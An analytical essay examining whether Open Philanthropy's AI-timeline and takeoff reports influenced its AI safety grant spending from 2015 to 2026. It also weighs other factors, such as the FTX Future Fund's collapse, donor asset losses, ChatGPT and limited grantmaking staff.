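| 2015 | About $1.2 million | One grant, to the Future of Life Institute |
| 2017 | At least $30 million | OpenAI alone |
| 2019 | At least $55 million | CSET alone |
| 2021 | At least $46.9 million | CSET alone, in two grants |
| 2016, 2018 and 2020 | At most about $80 million together | What remains of the 2015–2021 total |
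| 2022 | $62.1 million | Technical safety, without evaluations or policy |
| 2023 | $43.4 million | Technical safety, without evaluations or policy |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $351 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |

Spending fell sharply in 2024, measured by the narrower count used for 2022 and 2023. The 2024 figure is almost four times the 2023 figure because it covers more kinds of work.

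The first grant was Open Philanthropy's contribution to the research competition that Elon Musk also funded. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* lists it at $1.2 million, and Forbes India's *Change agents* rounds it to $1 million.

### The weight of OpenAI and CSET

Most of the money before 2022 went to two grantees, OpenAI and the Georgetown think tank CSET. After its first $55 million, CSET received another $8 million from Open Philanthropy in January 2021. In August it received $38.92 million more to cover three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. An article on CSET's website instead put the August grant at $42 million and the centre's total funding at over $100 million. Both grant figures fit that total, but Open Philanthropy's own grant page also gives $38.92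 million.

A straight line through the annual totals for the AI focus area from 2015 to 2021 rises by $9.34 million a year, at 2020 prices. Extended to 2025 with inflation of 1.75% a year, the line reaches $105 million.

That forecast implies that Open Philanthropy committed roughly $215 million over the seven years, or about $31 million a year. The $105 million forecast for 2025 is about $96 million at 2020 prices. The trend line rises by $9.34 million a year, so its value for 2018 is about $65 million lower, or $31 million. A line fitted in the usual way passes through the average of its data, and 2018 is the middle year, so $31 million is also the yearly average. OpenAI and CSET received about $132 million of the total, or roughly 60%. All the other grantees shared a little over $80 million, about $12 million a year.

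The upward trend is weak evidence of steady growth. The trend line explains only 42% of the variation between years. If there were no real trend, chance would still produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 11% of the time with seven data points. Much of the slope comes from the grants to OpenAI and CSET. Without them, the line would rise by less than $4 million a year. The typical grant didn't clearly get larger over time either. Across 107 grants, the date explains only 0.4% of the variation in size.

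When a few grants make up most of the total, small shifts in timing can change which years have the highest spending. Open Philanthropy approved CSET's first grant, for $55 million, in January 2019. If it had approved the grant a few weeks earlier, the money would have counted toward 2018 instead, even if no one's beliefs about AI were any different.

The peaks are also much lower if each grant is spread over the years it was meant to cover. Open Philanthropy planned to pay OpenAI $10 million a year. For the table below, I assume that CSET's two multi-year grants also arrived in equal annual instalments, starting in the year of approval, and that the $8 million arrived in one payment.

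| Year | New commitments to OpenAI and CSET | Estimated payments to OpenAI and CSET |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $30 million | $10 million |
| 2018 | None | $10 million |
| 2019 | $55 million | $21 million |
| 2020 | None | $11 million |
| 2021 | $46.9 million | $32 million |
| 2022 | None | $24 million |
| 2023 | None | $24 million |

Commitments are better for testing whether a report influenced the budget, because they show when leaders made their decisions. But a large commitment can make spending in later years look low. The August 2021 grant gave CSET enough money to last through 2025, so Open Philanthropy could commit nothing more to it for several years without forcing it to cut its work.

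It is also debatable whether all of this money was for AI safety. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. OpenAI's instalment for that year was larger than this, so the estimate must have left out at least part of it. There is a good case for leaving it out, since most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable. But Open Philanthropy made the grant to influence how OpenAI handled safety, so it belongs in a record of what the funder was willing to spend on the problem.

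80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's database to estimate that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, spent about $40 million on AI safety worldwide in 2019. That is less than the full CSET grant, so 80,000 Hours must have counted the grant over several years or left part of it out.

These totals exclude Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, an AI company that presented itself as focused on safety. He took part in its $124 million funding round in 2021, buying a stake rather than making a grant.

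### Three totals for 2024

Estimates of AI safety commitments in 2024 range from $28 million to $168 million, depending on the scope.

That October, Tom Barnes published the lowest figure, $28 million for technical safety so far that year, in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. He downloaded the grants database, kept the AI focus area, removed the policy grants and sorted the rest by type, mostly from their names. He warned that he had certainly made some errors. About $19 million of the total was for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do, and most of those grants came from a single request for proposals.

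Excluding evaluations, Barnes counted $62.1 million in technical funding in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023, and projected $10.8 million for 2024. This 83% fall over two years exaggerates the decline in technical funding, because evaluations had become the largest part of it. If we include them and assume that grants continued at the same pace, the 2024 total is about $34 million, which is still at least 45% below 2022.

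Barnes was also concerned about what the grants funded. He separated research intended to make systems safer now, such as work on controlling them or understanding how they work, from investments that pay off later, such as training people and measuring risks. Most of the money went to these investments. He worried that evaluations would show very clearly how dangerous systems emerge but would not stop anyone from building them.

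A count of the whole AI focus area for 2024 gives about $64 million. It differs from Barnes's count mainly because it includes policy grants, which Barnes had removed. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $6 million to the research organisation RAND, to be spent as its president, Jason Matheny, chose. Matheny, who had been the founding director of CSET, gave the money to RAND's centre for technology and security policy. If technical grants came to about $34 million for the year, the other $30 million or so went to policy.

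Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the highest total, $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. This is $104 million more than the focus-area count, even though Coefficient Giving doesn't list policy among the work included. If it left policy out, the gap is even larger for the work both counts cover.

One reason is that Open Philanthropy filed some AI safety grants under other headings. It gave about $1 million to ARENA, a programme that trains engineers for technical work on AI alignment, and about $740,000 to the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre, and filed both under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". But in 2022 it filed a $1.5 million grant for MATS, another programme that trains alignment researchers, under the AI focus area. A search of that area alone would therefore miss the funding for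 ARENA and the London Initiative.

It would take more than a hundred grants the size of those to ARENA and the London centre, or fewer but much larger ones, to account for $104 million. Some grants are also never made public, and others may have been added to the database only after people had counted. Coefficient Giving's post doesn't list the grants behind its total, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

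Whether AI safety funding in 2024 was above or below its earlier trend depends on which spending is counted. Extending the 2015–2021 trend line gives about $93 million for 2024. The focus-area count, which has the same scope as the trend line, is about 30% below that figure, while Coefficient Giving's total is about 80% above it.

### The increase in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving has described its scope the same way each year since 2024, so the recent increase is easier to measure. Commitments slightly more than doubled, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. For 2026, Coefficient Giving said it was on track for over $1 billion, nearly three times the 2025 figure and about six times the 2024 figure. It attributed the faster pace partly to signs that transformative AI might arrive sooner and partly to money it expects from other donors.

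The 2025 total is more than three times the $105 million that the trend line gives, but much of the difference could be because the total covers more than the AI focus area. In 2024 the focus area received 38% as much as Coefficient Giving's broader total. If the same was true in 2025, it received about $134 million, which is only 27% above the forecast. Other choices about what to include can give a higher total than Coefficient Giving's own. The public grants in its AI fund and its general fund for catastrophic risks add up to about $400 million for 2025.

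Scope cannot explain the increase in 2026. The line gives about $117 million for that year, while the same 38% of $1 billion is about $380 million, more than three times as much.

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Some of the grants were much larger than before. Coefficient Giving describes these as recent:

| Grantee | Amount | Purpose |
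|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | A new organisation, led by Geoffrey Irving, for rigorous alignment research |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million over two years | Expanding a technical research lab that studies how to control AI systems |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Roughly tripling its capacity to track AI progress |
| An institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million at first | Encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety |

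The grant to Resolution is Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety. It is almost three times as large as the first grant to CSET and over five times as large as the grant to OpenAI. The grant to Epoch AI is more than double what it received over the previous four years.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put Redwood's grant at $36 million in the headline. That is close to half the amount Coefficient Giving announced, so the headline figure may cover one year or a different grant.

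If all four grants date from 2026, they account for at least $308 million, or a little under a third of the expected total. The largest grants would then make up a smaller share of spending than in 2015 to 2021, when two grantees received about 60% of the money. The rest of the 2026 spending, almost $700 million, would still be about twice the 2025 total.

Some of the money committed in 2026 will pay for work in later years. The grants to Redwood and Epoch AI make up at least $138 million of the commitment total, but come to about $58 million a year when spread evenly over their terms. If multi-year grants make up more of the 2026 total than they did in 2024, the amount available to researchers each year has grown less than sixfold.

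### AI's share of all giving

AI safety received a small part of Open Philanthropy's money in its early years. Longterm Wiki, citing an analysis on the forum LessWrong, gives $336 million for AI safety out of $2.8 billion in total giving, or about 12%. It labels the AI figure 2017–2024, which is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Subtracting Coefficient Giving's $168 million for 2024 would leave $168 million for 2017–2023, but the grants to OpenAI and CSET and Barnes's counts for 2022 and 2023 already total $237 million. The analysis probably covered a shorter period or fewer types of grants.

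By 2025 the share was much higher. Coefficient Giving reportedly gave about $1 billion in total that year, so the $351 million for AI safety was about 35%. The donors' own giving is a less reliable basis for comparison, because their fiscal year may not match the calendar year, Coefficient Giving also has other donors, and commitments can include money for later years. Tuna and Moskovitz gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025, according to Forbes India, and $351 million is up to 58% of that. Over their lifetimes, the couple have given more to global health than to any other cause.

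In 2026 AI safety was on course to receive about as much as the charities that GiveWell recommends, which work mainly on global health. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reported that those charities were allocated $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving had also committed more than $150 million to biosecurity, which aims to prevent pandemics and other biological disasters. If AI safety receives about $1 billion in 2026, the three causes will total at least $2.15 billion, so AI safety will make up at most about 47% of all Coefficient Giving's giving.

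Much of the $1 billion allocated to GiveWell's recommendations had not yet become grants, though. Reid reported that by 30 November, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of the recommended grants that year, worth $373.4 million. AI safety's share would be larger if we counted only grants that staff had approved.

Comparing AI safety with biosecurity is more useful, because Open Philanthropy funded both largely to prevent global catastrophes. Biosecurity funding grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, while AI safety's share of the combined total went from 85% to 84%. That share would be about 87% in 2026 if AI safety funding reached $1 billion and biosecurity received only the $150 million. A forecast of earlier transformative AI would be a reason to give AI safety a larger share, but funding for both areas roughly doubled in 2025.

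## Did spending move when the reports were written or published?

Open Philanthropy's leaders could read drafts of the reports months before the public could. To compare the reports with the spending record, we need to know when those leaders could first have acted on each one.

| Report | Argument available inside by | Publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | November 2019 | 18 September 2020 | At least 10 months |
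| Semi-informative priors | 9 December 2020 | 25 March 2021 | At least 3 months |
| Explosive growth | Some time before June 2021 | 17 June 2021 | Unknown |
| Takeoff speeds | December 2021 | Late January 2023 | At least 13 months |

Roodman reviewed Cotra's draft in April 2020, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. The next month, Karnofsky reported that three write-ups on AI timelines were "in relatively late stages". Cotra shared hers on the forum LessWrong that September, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), and said she had written most of it before July. She asked readers not to spread its main graphs widely, partly because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

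Davidson was still a new hire in May 2020. *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) is dated 9 December, so he had a draft ready for reviewers by then, and Open Philanthropy announced the finished report in March 2021. In his summary of the growth report, Davidson thanks Karnofsky for prompting the investigation. He also thanks Muehlhauser, who had announced the first CSET grant, and Alexander Berger, later the organisation's chief executive, for comments.

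The takeoff report has the longest known gap between writing and publication. In a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, an engineer who worked on the report said that Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, responding to feedback and checking the results, and had a nearly final text well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

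The engineer was recalling events from about four years earlier, but other evidence supports the account. Scott Alexander, quoted on the index page *Ajeya Cotra*, wrote that Cotra moved her median to 2040 partly because she had read Davidson's framework and found it convincing. She announced the change in August 2022, five months before Davidson's report came out. Some outsiders also knew the argument before publication, since Epoch AI's staff coded the model and ran its simulations, as they explain in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

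The early date also bears on whether Open Philanthropy held back its alarming takeoff forecast until such forecasts became respectable. A cynic might suspect this because the report came out about two months after ChatGPT. Another commenter in the same discussion thought a deliberate delay unlikely, because in two months a slow bureaucracy would have had to notice the change in mood, revise its policy, tell its staff and polish a long report. The commenter added that worldview investigations usually took more than a year and ended with a long round of expert review.

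### When an effect could first appear

A forecast could affect Open Philanthropy's grant decisions once its decision makers learned of it, even before publication. Any effect on its own budget should therefore follow the date a report was shared internally. Publication matters more for indirect effects, such as persuading a researcher to enter the field and later apply for a grant.

The internal date is only the earliest that spending could have started to respond. In January 2021, more than a year after her first draft, Cotra was still working out how much risk the last long-termist dollar could remove, according to her *AMA*. Her forecast could affect the funding bar partly through that estimate, but staff would then have had to find and approve suitable grants. A leader who became more worried after reading the draft could have acted sooner.

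Open Philanthropy also planned not to increase its total giving much in 2019 or 2020, so flat totals in those years would be very weak evidence of whether Cotra's draft had persuaded anyone.

### Spending before and after Cotra's draft

OpenAI and CSET received about 60% of the money committed before 2022, so any comparison of yearly averages depends heavily on which side of the dividing line their grants fall. These are the average yearly commitments to those two grantees alone:

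| Dividing line | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2019 | $7.5 million (2015–2018) | $34 million (2019–2021) | +353% |
| Start of 2020 | $17 million (2015–2019) | $23.5 million (2020–2021) | +38% |
| Start of 2021 | $14.2 million (2015–2020) | $46.9 million (2021) | +231% |
| Start of 2021, with a longer period after | $14.2 million (2015–2020) | $15.6 million (2021–2023) | +10% |

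The first row dates Cotra's draft only by its year, 2019, and shows commitments more than quadrupling. But Open Philanthropy approved CSET's $55 million that January, ten months before the date of her known draft. The second row counts that grant as coming before the draft, and most of the increase disappears. The last two rows start soon after publication, and they differ only because one stops in 2021 while the other includes two years without a new commitment to either grantee.

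The grants to everyone else were steadier, averaging about $12 million a year up to 2021. Extending their upward trend gives less than $28 million for 2022. Technical grants alone came to $62.1 million that year, more than twice as much, although inflation explains a little of the difference.

This jump is the best evidence in the yearly figures that the reports affected how much was spent. It came in the third year after Cotra's draft, which would have given staff time to find grantees, and the year after Davidson built his first takeoff model.

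Neither report explains the jump well. Cotra's result was later than several of her colleagues had expected, so for them it was a reason to spend less or later. Davidson's model pointed to earlier dates, but it was a spreadsheet in December 2021. He spent most of 2022 testing it, so it is unlikely to have shaped grants that staff were already preparing at the start of that year.

### The CSET renewal

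The other large change near a report's date came in August 2021, when Open Philanthropy committed $38.92 million to CSET. That was two months after Davidson published the growth report and five months after his report on semi-informative priors. From the timing alone, the grant looks like a response to those reports.

But this grant continued support that Open Philanthropy began in January 2019, before any of the reports existed, at $11 million a year. The two 2021 grants brought CSET's total to about $102 million through 2025, or roughly $14.6 million a year over seven years. So most of the 2021 money kept an existing centre running at its existing scale, and the yearly rate rose by only about a third.

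The renewal is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy's leaders had become more convinced that AI would matter soon, because they could have renewed the grant without changing their views from 2019. Forecasts could still have affected the decision. The first grant had more than two years left to run, so there was no deadline, and the leaders might have waited if they had come to think that AI was unlikely to matter for a century.

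### The fall after the takeoff report

Technical grants other than evaluations fell by 30% in 2023, the year the takeoff report came out, and Barnes projected a 2024 total 83% below the peak. Of the four reports, this one's effect on spending should be the easiest to detect, because it gave the earliest dates and the strongest reason for a larger budget.

Whether spending rose or fell "after the report" depends on which date we use:

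- **Internal date, December 2021.** Technical grants averaged about $39 million a year in 2022–2024, more than three times the earlier average for everyone except OpenAI and CSET.
- **Publication, January 2023.** They averaged about $27 million a year in 2023 and 2024, less than half the figure for 2022.

The internal date is better for testing influence, but the threefold increase is misleading because grants to everyone else had already been growing. Extending that trend gives an average of up to $32 million for 2022–2024. The actual average was only modestly higher, and all of the excess came in the first two years. Leaders spent less each year while Davidson was completing and presenting his argument, which is hard to explain if it had given them a lasting reason to spend more on technical work.

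The report could still have had some influence even though spending fell. Leaders may have found it interesting but too uncertain to act on. In a post introducing it, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson described his probabilities as "still very much in flux", and a GovAI event notice, *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, still referred to a "draft paper" that March. Davidson also thought AI able to do all cognitive work was unlikely to arrive by 2030, so a funder who accepted his forecast didn't have to spend most of its money in 2023. Although that would explain why spending did not jump, it would not explain the fall.

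The money may also have gone to policy work or other grants that Barnes left out. Coefficient Giving has a broader total for 2024, but there is no comparable published total for 2022, so we can't tell whether AI safety funding as a whole fell.

The takeoff report may have shifted money toward evaluations, where funding grew while other technical grants shrank. Evaluations made up 68% of the technical money that Barnes counted in 2024. A funder who expected takeoff to last only about three years would have a good reason to pay for ways of measuring what AI could do. If so, the report changed what the money was spent on without raising the total.

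But most of the evaluation grants came from one request for proposals, so a single decision could explain most of the shift. Better language models also gave funders a reason to want better tests, whether or not they had read Davidson's report.

The fall also fits poorly with the justification explanation, under which spending should have continued on its earlier path. Instead, technical grants moved in the opposite direction to the forecast, as we would expect if something else was driving them.

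### The rise in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety doubled in 2025 and were on course to nearly triple in 2026. The takeoff report implied an increase, and this one was far larger than any earlier change. But it began about two years after the report was published and three years after Davidson had a working model.

A three-year delay is plausible, because organisations that can absorb large grants take time to build, but leaders had much newer evidence by then. Cotra had revised her forecast in 2022, and later researchers had replaced the growth rates that she and Davidson used. Coefficient Giving attributed its faster pace partly to signs that transformative AI might arrive sooner. Expectations about timing therefore probably affected the budget, but they may not have come from reports written several years earlier.

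Biosecurity funding more than doubled in 2025 too, and AI safety's share of the combined total hardly changed. This also weakens the case that the reports explain that year's increase in AI safety spending.

The same delay also doesn't easily explain what happened after the other reports. If forecasts took about four years to affect spending, Cotra's draft of November 2019 should have affected it in late 2023 and 2024, but technical grants were falling then. That fall is hard to explain as a delayed response by leaders to her later-than-expected date, because by then she had already revised the date to be ten years earlier.

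### What a dozen yearly totals can show

There are only 12 yearly spending figures from 2015 to 2026, and they don't form a single series because people counted different things in different years.

The reports also came too close together for their effects on spending to be separated. Open Philanthropy had the arguments of all four within about 25 months, and it published all four within about 28. The calendar years immediately after it had the arguments were 2020, 2021 (for two of the reports) and 2022. If spending were equally likely to rise or fall each year regardless of the reports, it would rise in all three years one time in eight. In a growing field the chance would be higher, so a rise in all three years would not be convincing evidence that the reports increased spending.

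Large grants make the problem worse. A typical year between 2015 and 2021 missed the trend line by about $26 million, a figure that follows from the line's slope and from the 42% of the variation it explains. That is nearly as much as the average yearly commitment of $31 million. If we compare the five years up to 2019 with the two after, and treat $26 million as the ordinary variation between years, the smallest change that would pass a standard statistical test is about

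2.57 × $26 million × √(1/5 + 1/2) ≈ $56 million a year.

The two fractions reflect the number of years on each side, and 2.57 is the usual cutoff for so few data points. A report would therefore have had to raise yearly spending by almost twice its average level for the effect to be detectable in the totals. The 9–24% increase that Cotra's report implied in the earlier example is about $3–7 million a year, so leaders could have followed her conclusions exactly without a detectable change.

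Spending could have fallen in 2023 and 2024 even if the takeoff report pushed it up, because some other change could have pushed it down more. Only a record of what Open Philanthropy's leaders would have done without the report could show whether this happened.

### Which kinds of influence fit the dates

The spending record does not fit a large, prompt effect on total spending. The biggest commitments before 2021 came too early to be a result of the reports, the CSET renewal mostly continued existing support, and technical grants fell soon after the report that gave the strongest reason to increase them. The record also does not support the idea that publication itself led to new spending. A small effect on the level of spending remains possible at any of the dates when the reports were written or published.

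The reports may also have affected spending slowly, but the yearly figures can't test this idea unless its supporters specify how long the delay was. If a report can take up to five years to affect spending, every year from 2020 to 2026 falls within that period for at least one report. Supporters could then credit any increase to the reports and explain any decrease by saying the effect hadn't happened yet.

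There is better evidence of indirect influence. Alexander's account of Cotra's revision suggests that the takeoff work changed a senior colleague's mind months before it was published. One commenter, who had worked at a centre that Open Philanthropy funded, also thought it changed minds more than further work on the biological anchors would have, but doubted that this had much effect on technical grants. Staff and researchers already preferred to prepare for AI arriving early, because they thought they could do more good then. If so, a forecast could persuade its readers without changing which technical projects they chose.

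The dates are also consistent with the takeoff report having changed what the money was spent on, since most technical funding went to evaluations in the year after it came out. To credit the report with that shift, we would need to know why staff issued the request for proposals that led to most of those grants, and whether they had planned it before they read Davidson's model.

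## What else moved AI safety funding after 2022?

By the time Davidson published the takeoff report in late January 2023, another large funder of AI safety had collapsed, Open Philanthropy's donors had lost about half of their available assets, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Cotra was just taking charge of the technical safety grants, which no single person had led since 2021. Any of these events could have changed spending on AI safety, regardless of what Open Philanthropy's leaders thought of Davidson's forecast.

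### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, according to *Future Fund*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including roughly $20 million for AI. At that pace it would have given AI projects more than $60 million a year, about the same as Barnes's total for Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2022.

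The FTX Future Fund probably kept Open Philanthropy's spending down while it lasted. The two supported some of the same organisations, so a project with money from FTX needed less from other funders. They also drew on the same small pool of staff. Nick Beckstead managed Open Philanthropy's technical safety team until he left in 2021 (Cotra 2023, *New roles on my team*), and he went on to run the Future Fund.

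FTX collapsed in November 2022 and the fund shut down. Karnofsky soon announced that Open Philanthropy would pause most new commitments to AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism movement. Many more projects would compete for its money, and its donors' assets had shrunk, so it had to raise its bar for funding. During the pause, which lasted less than two months, staff could still approve urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear the new bar.

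In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) explained how he set the bar for longtermist grants. He and his team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX funders had made. They estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist money had to last 20 to 50 years, then chose a cut-off that kept spending at a reasonable level. About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in those 18 months went to grants that would have cleared the new bar outright. Another 30% went to grants that would have cleared it under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate.

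The higher bar alone could explain the 2023 fall in technical grants that Barnes found. If Open Philanthropy had received the same proposals as in 2022 and funded 40–70% of the $62.1 million, it would have given $25–43 million. Barnes counted $43.4 million. The comparison is rough because Karnofsky's percentages cover all longtermist causes and new proposals kept arriving.

Karnofsky's explanation of the spending limit gives no date for transformative AI. Suppose he had planned to spend all the longtermist money by 2040, the median date Cotra had announced five months earlier. At the 5% real return he used, a funder can spend about 8% of the starting capital each year if the money must last 20 years, and about 8.6% if it must last the 18 years through 2040. The change would have been much larger for a funder who had planned on 50 years, which allows only about 5.5% a year.

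In the longer run, the Future Fund's collapse gave Open Philanthropy a reason to spend more. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) recalled that staff had expected the fund to eventually grant tens of billions of dollars. Its collapse cut their estimate of future funding for preventing global catastrophes by more than half. By default, they assume that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, so they expected the next dollar to do more than twice as much good as before. In the earlier worked example, even the takeoff report raised the value of a dollar by only 95%.

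Suppose that FTX and Open Philanthropy each gave $50 million a year to a field, and that the last dollar only just cleared the bar for funding. When FTX disappears, the next dollar does twice as much good. Open Philanthropy should then give $100 million to fill the gap if its bar stays the same, but keep giving $50 million if its bar doubles. Karnofsky similarly predicted that longtermist funding would probably stay flat or rise despite the higher bar.

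But if the takeoff report had also persuaded the leaders that AI grants were worth 95% more, they should have given about $98 million, even with the doubled bar. Berger reported that grants to prevent catastrophes had not increased much in 2023. So either the leaders had not changed their minds that much, or something other than FTX and the higher bar stopped them from acting.

FTX's collapse also led to a burst of grants that could be mistaken for an effect of the reports. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited applications from people who had never received the money FTX promised them, and from people who had received it but wanted to return it to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy intended to judge them by the same standard as its other longtermist applicants, while considering the benefits of continuity. It warned that it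 might reject a sizeable fraction.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that FTX had promised grants to hundreds of people. Because FTX had failed, she made about 50 grants in some six weeks, having never led one before. Anyone testing the reports' influence should therefore leave these grants out. Their dates alone would suggest that she was acting on her own forecast, just before a colleague published an even more alarming one.

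### The donors' fortune

Open Philanthropy had planned to double its total giving in 2022 and triple it by 2025. Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy changed these plans midway through 2022 because the stock market was falling. It still raised its giving from about $400 million to more than $650 million, but it cut its tentative allocation for GiveWell's recommended charities from $500 million to $350 million and dropped its goals for 2024 and 2025.

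The donors' available assets fell by about half during 2022. Much of the loss came from shares in Meta, which owns Facebook. By March 2024, the donors had recovered about half of the loss, so their assets were still 25% below the level at the end of 2021 but 50% above the low point.

The effect on AI safety spending is less obvious than the effect on total spending. Berger argued that the loss should reduce spending on global health more than spending on catastrophic risks, because the health grants were closer together in value. For example, a funder might have ten possible grants of equal size in each area. The health grants are worth between 1 and 1.45 units per dollar, in steps of 0.05, while the catastrophic-risk grants are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. If the funder raises its minimum from 1 to 1.25 units per dollar, it rules out five of the health grants but only one of the catastrophic-risk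 grants.

Karnofsky's ranking suggests that the longtermist grants were less protected than this, since the new bar would have ruled out 30–60% of them by value. But besides allowing for the loss of assets, he had to make room for FTX's former grantees and a growing field.

Before 2022, good grants were scarcer than money, so a smaller fortune would have made little difference to AI safety. Berger wrote that the longtermist fields had since matured enough to use more money, so the losses came just as a lack of money began to matter. They would have hidden some of any increase in spending that Davidson's draft caused that year. The recovery in 2023 and early 2024 could look like a delayed response to his published report.

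In 2026, the prospect of new donations became a reason to spend faster. Coefficient Giving was preparing for a possible wave of donations to the fields it works in, but did not know how much would arrive or when. Observers expect much of this money to come from people who own shares in Anthropic and other AI companies. Stan wrote in a 2026 article on AI safety funding that the wave would not come until those companies listed on the stock market. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic may also have increased the original donors' wealth.

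The expectation of new donors could raise spending before any of them give. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving argued that money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years. Its staff expected to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI in 2026, so new donors were not the main source of that year's increase.

Coefficient Giving was also expanding its work on global health and farm animal welfare. It had doubled the bar for its global health grants after the losses of 2022, and in 2026 it halved that bar. Growth in such different causes suggests that more money was available across the organisation. But rapid progress in AI can both raise the value of AI companies and lead forecasters to expect transformative AI sooner. If that happened here, donors would have become richer as timelines shortened, as the common-cause explanation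 predicts, even if no one at Coefficient Giving had read the four reports.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed. In 2023, many leading AI researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, Britain held an AI safety summit, and the US president issued an executive order on AI. Governments then began to set up AI safety institutes. Berger thought these events had greatly widened the range of policies people considered possible. He also thought the risks now received far more attention, but still very little money from other philanthropists. In his view, this gave Open Philanthropy more useful things to fund, and it was as eager as ever to fund them.

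The progress behind ChatGPT also changed Berger's mind. He wrote that rapid advances had led him to expect "more transformative outcomes from AI", while some colleagues were less surprised because they had already thought such breakthroughs likely. Berger had commented on Davidson's growth report in 2021 and became Open Philanthropy's sole chief executive in July 2023. If he still needed to see the technology improve before he changed his view, that progress probably did more to persuade him than the growth report. The reports may still partly explain why his colleagues were less surprised.

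ChatGPT probably also increased the number of people who could use a grant. Cotra wrote in October 2023 that large numbers of technical people had recently become much more interested in AI safety. A month earlier, a founder of the new safety organisation Apollo Research argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that the applicants in Apollo's current hiring round could have staffed a handful of new organisations. Cotra replied that Open Philanthropy aimed to spend more on AI safety, but that a new organisation would not necessarily find it easy to get Open Philanthropy funding.

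Part of the field's growth came before ChatGPT. Most of the grants Cotra had made by October 2023 were for groups that did not exist before 2021, or for research that had only recently become practical. Open Philanthropy was already supporting Redwood Research and the training programme MATS in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so it can't explain most of the jump in technical grants in 2022.

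It could explain much of what happened afterwards, including the shift towards evaluations. In late 2023, Cotra launched a request for proposals for benchmarks that test AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. She told 80,000 Hours that she wanted early evidence of whether such agents would become really effective. The request led to $25 million in grants, and a companion request about AI's effects on the world led to another $2–3 million. Berger described both requests as ways to understand the "onslaught" of new AI models.

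Cotra's wish for an early warning would fit a belief in a short takeoff, but the takeoff report's effect is very hard to tell apart from ChatGPT's. ChatGPT came out shortly before the report, made AI safety seem more urgent, and gave funders a reason to pay for the same kind of work.

### Too few people to approve grants

Open Philanthropy's whole technical safety team (Beckstead, Daniel Dewey and Catherine Olsson) took other jobs in 2021. Karnofsky then handled the larger technical grants, and Asya Bergal, who had worked part-time with the team, handled the smaller ones. Both later moved to other work. Cotra began making grants in October 2022 and spent the next few months mainly on FTX's former grantees. She then ran the technical programme alone until a colleague joined her in October 2023, when the biosecurity and AI governance teams had five people each.

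Cotra wrote that she had no time to create application forms or get to know academics who might work on safety. She thought that with more staff, her programme could easily at least double its grants. Her manager, Karnofsky, went on leave in March 2023 and later left the organisation. She told 80,000 Hours that the remaining leaders had less time and knew less about AI.

She also chose to work more slowly than she could have, because she wanted to understand each line of research well enough to defend it against critics. She admitted that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much with less effort. So the apparent shortage of staff was partly a choice about how to use their time.

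Peter Favaloro, who later set up a second technical grantmaking team, agreed that limited grantmaking capacity had held back technical grants for a year or two. But he added that when staff looked for the opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. More grantmakers would have helped, but perhaps less than Cotra expected, unless they could also help start new projects.

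Team size does not track spending very well either. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022 and that she had recommended a similar amount by October 2023. Both figures were considerably higher than those for the previous several years, when the programme had more staff. Open Philanthropy (2025) later reported $40 million for 2024 and expected more than $130 million for 2025.

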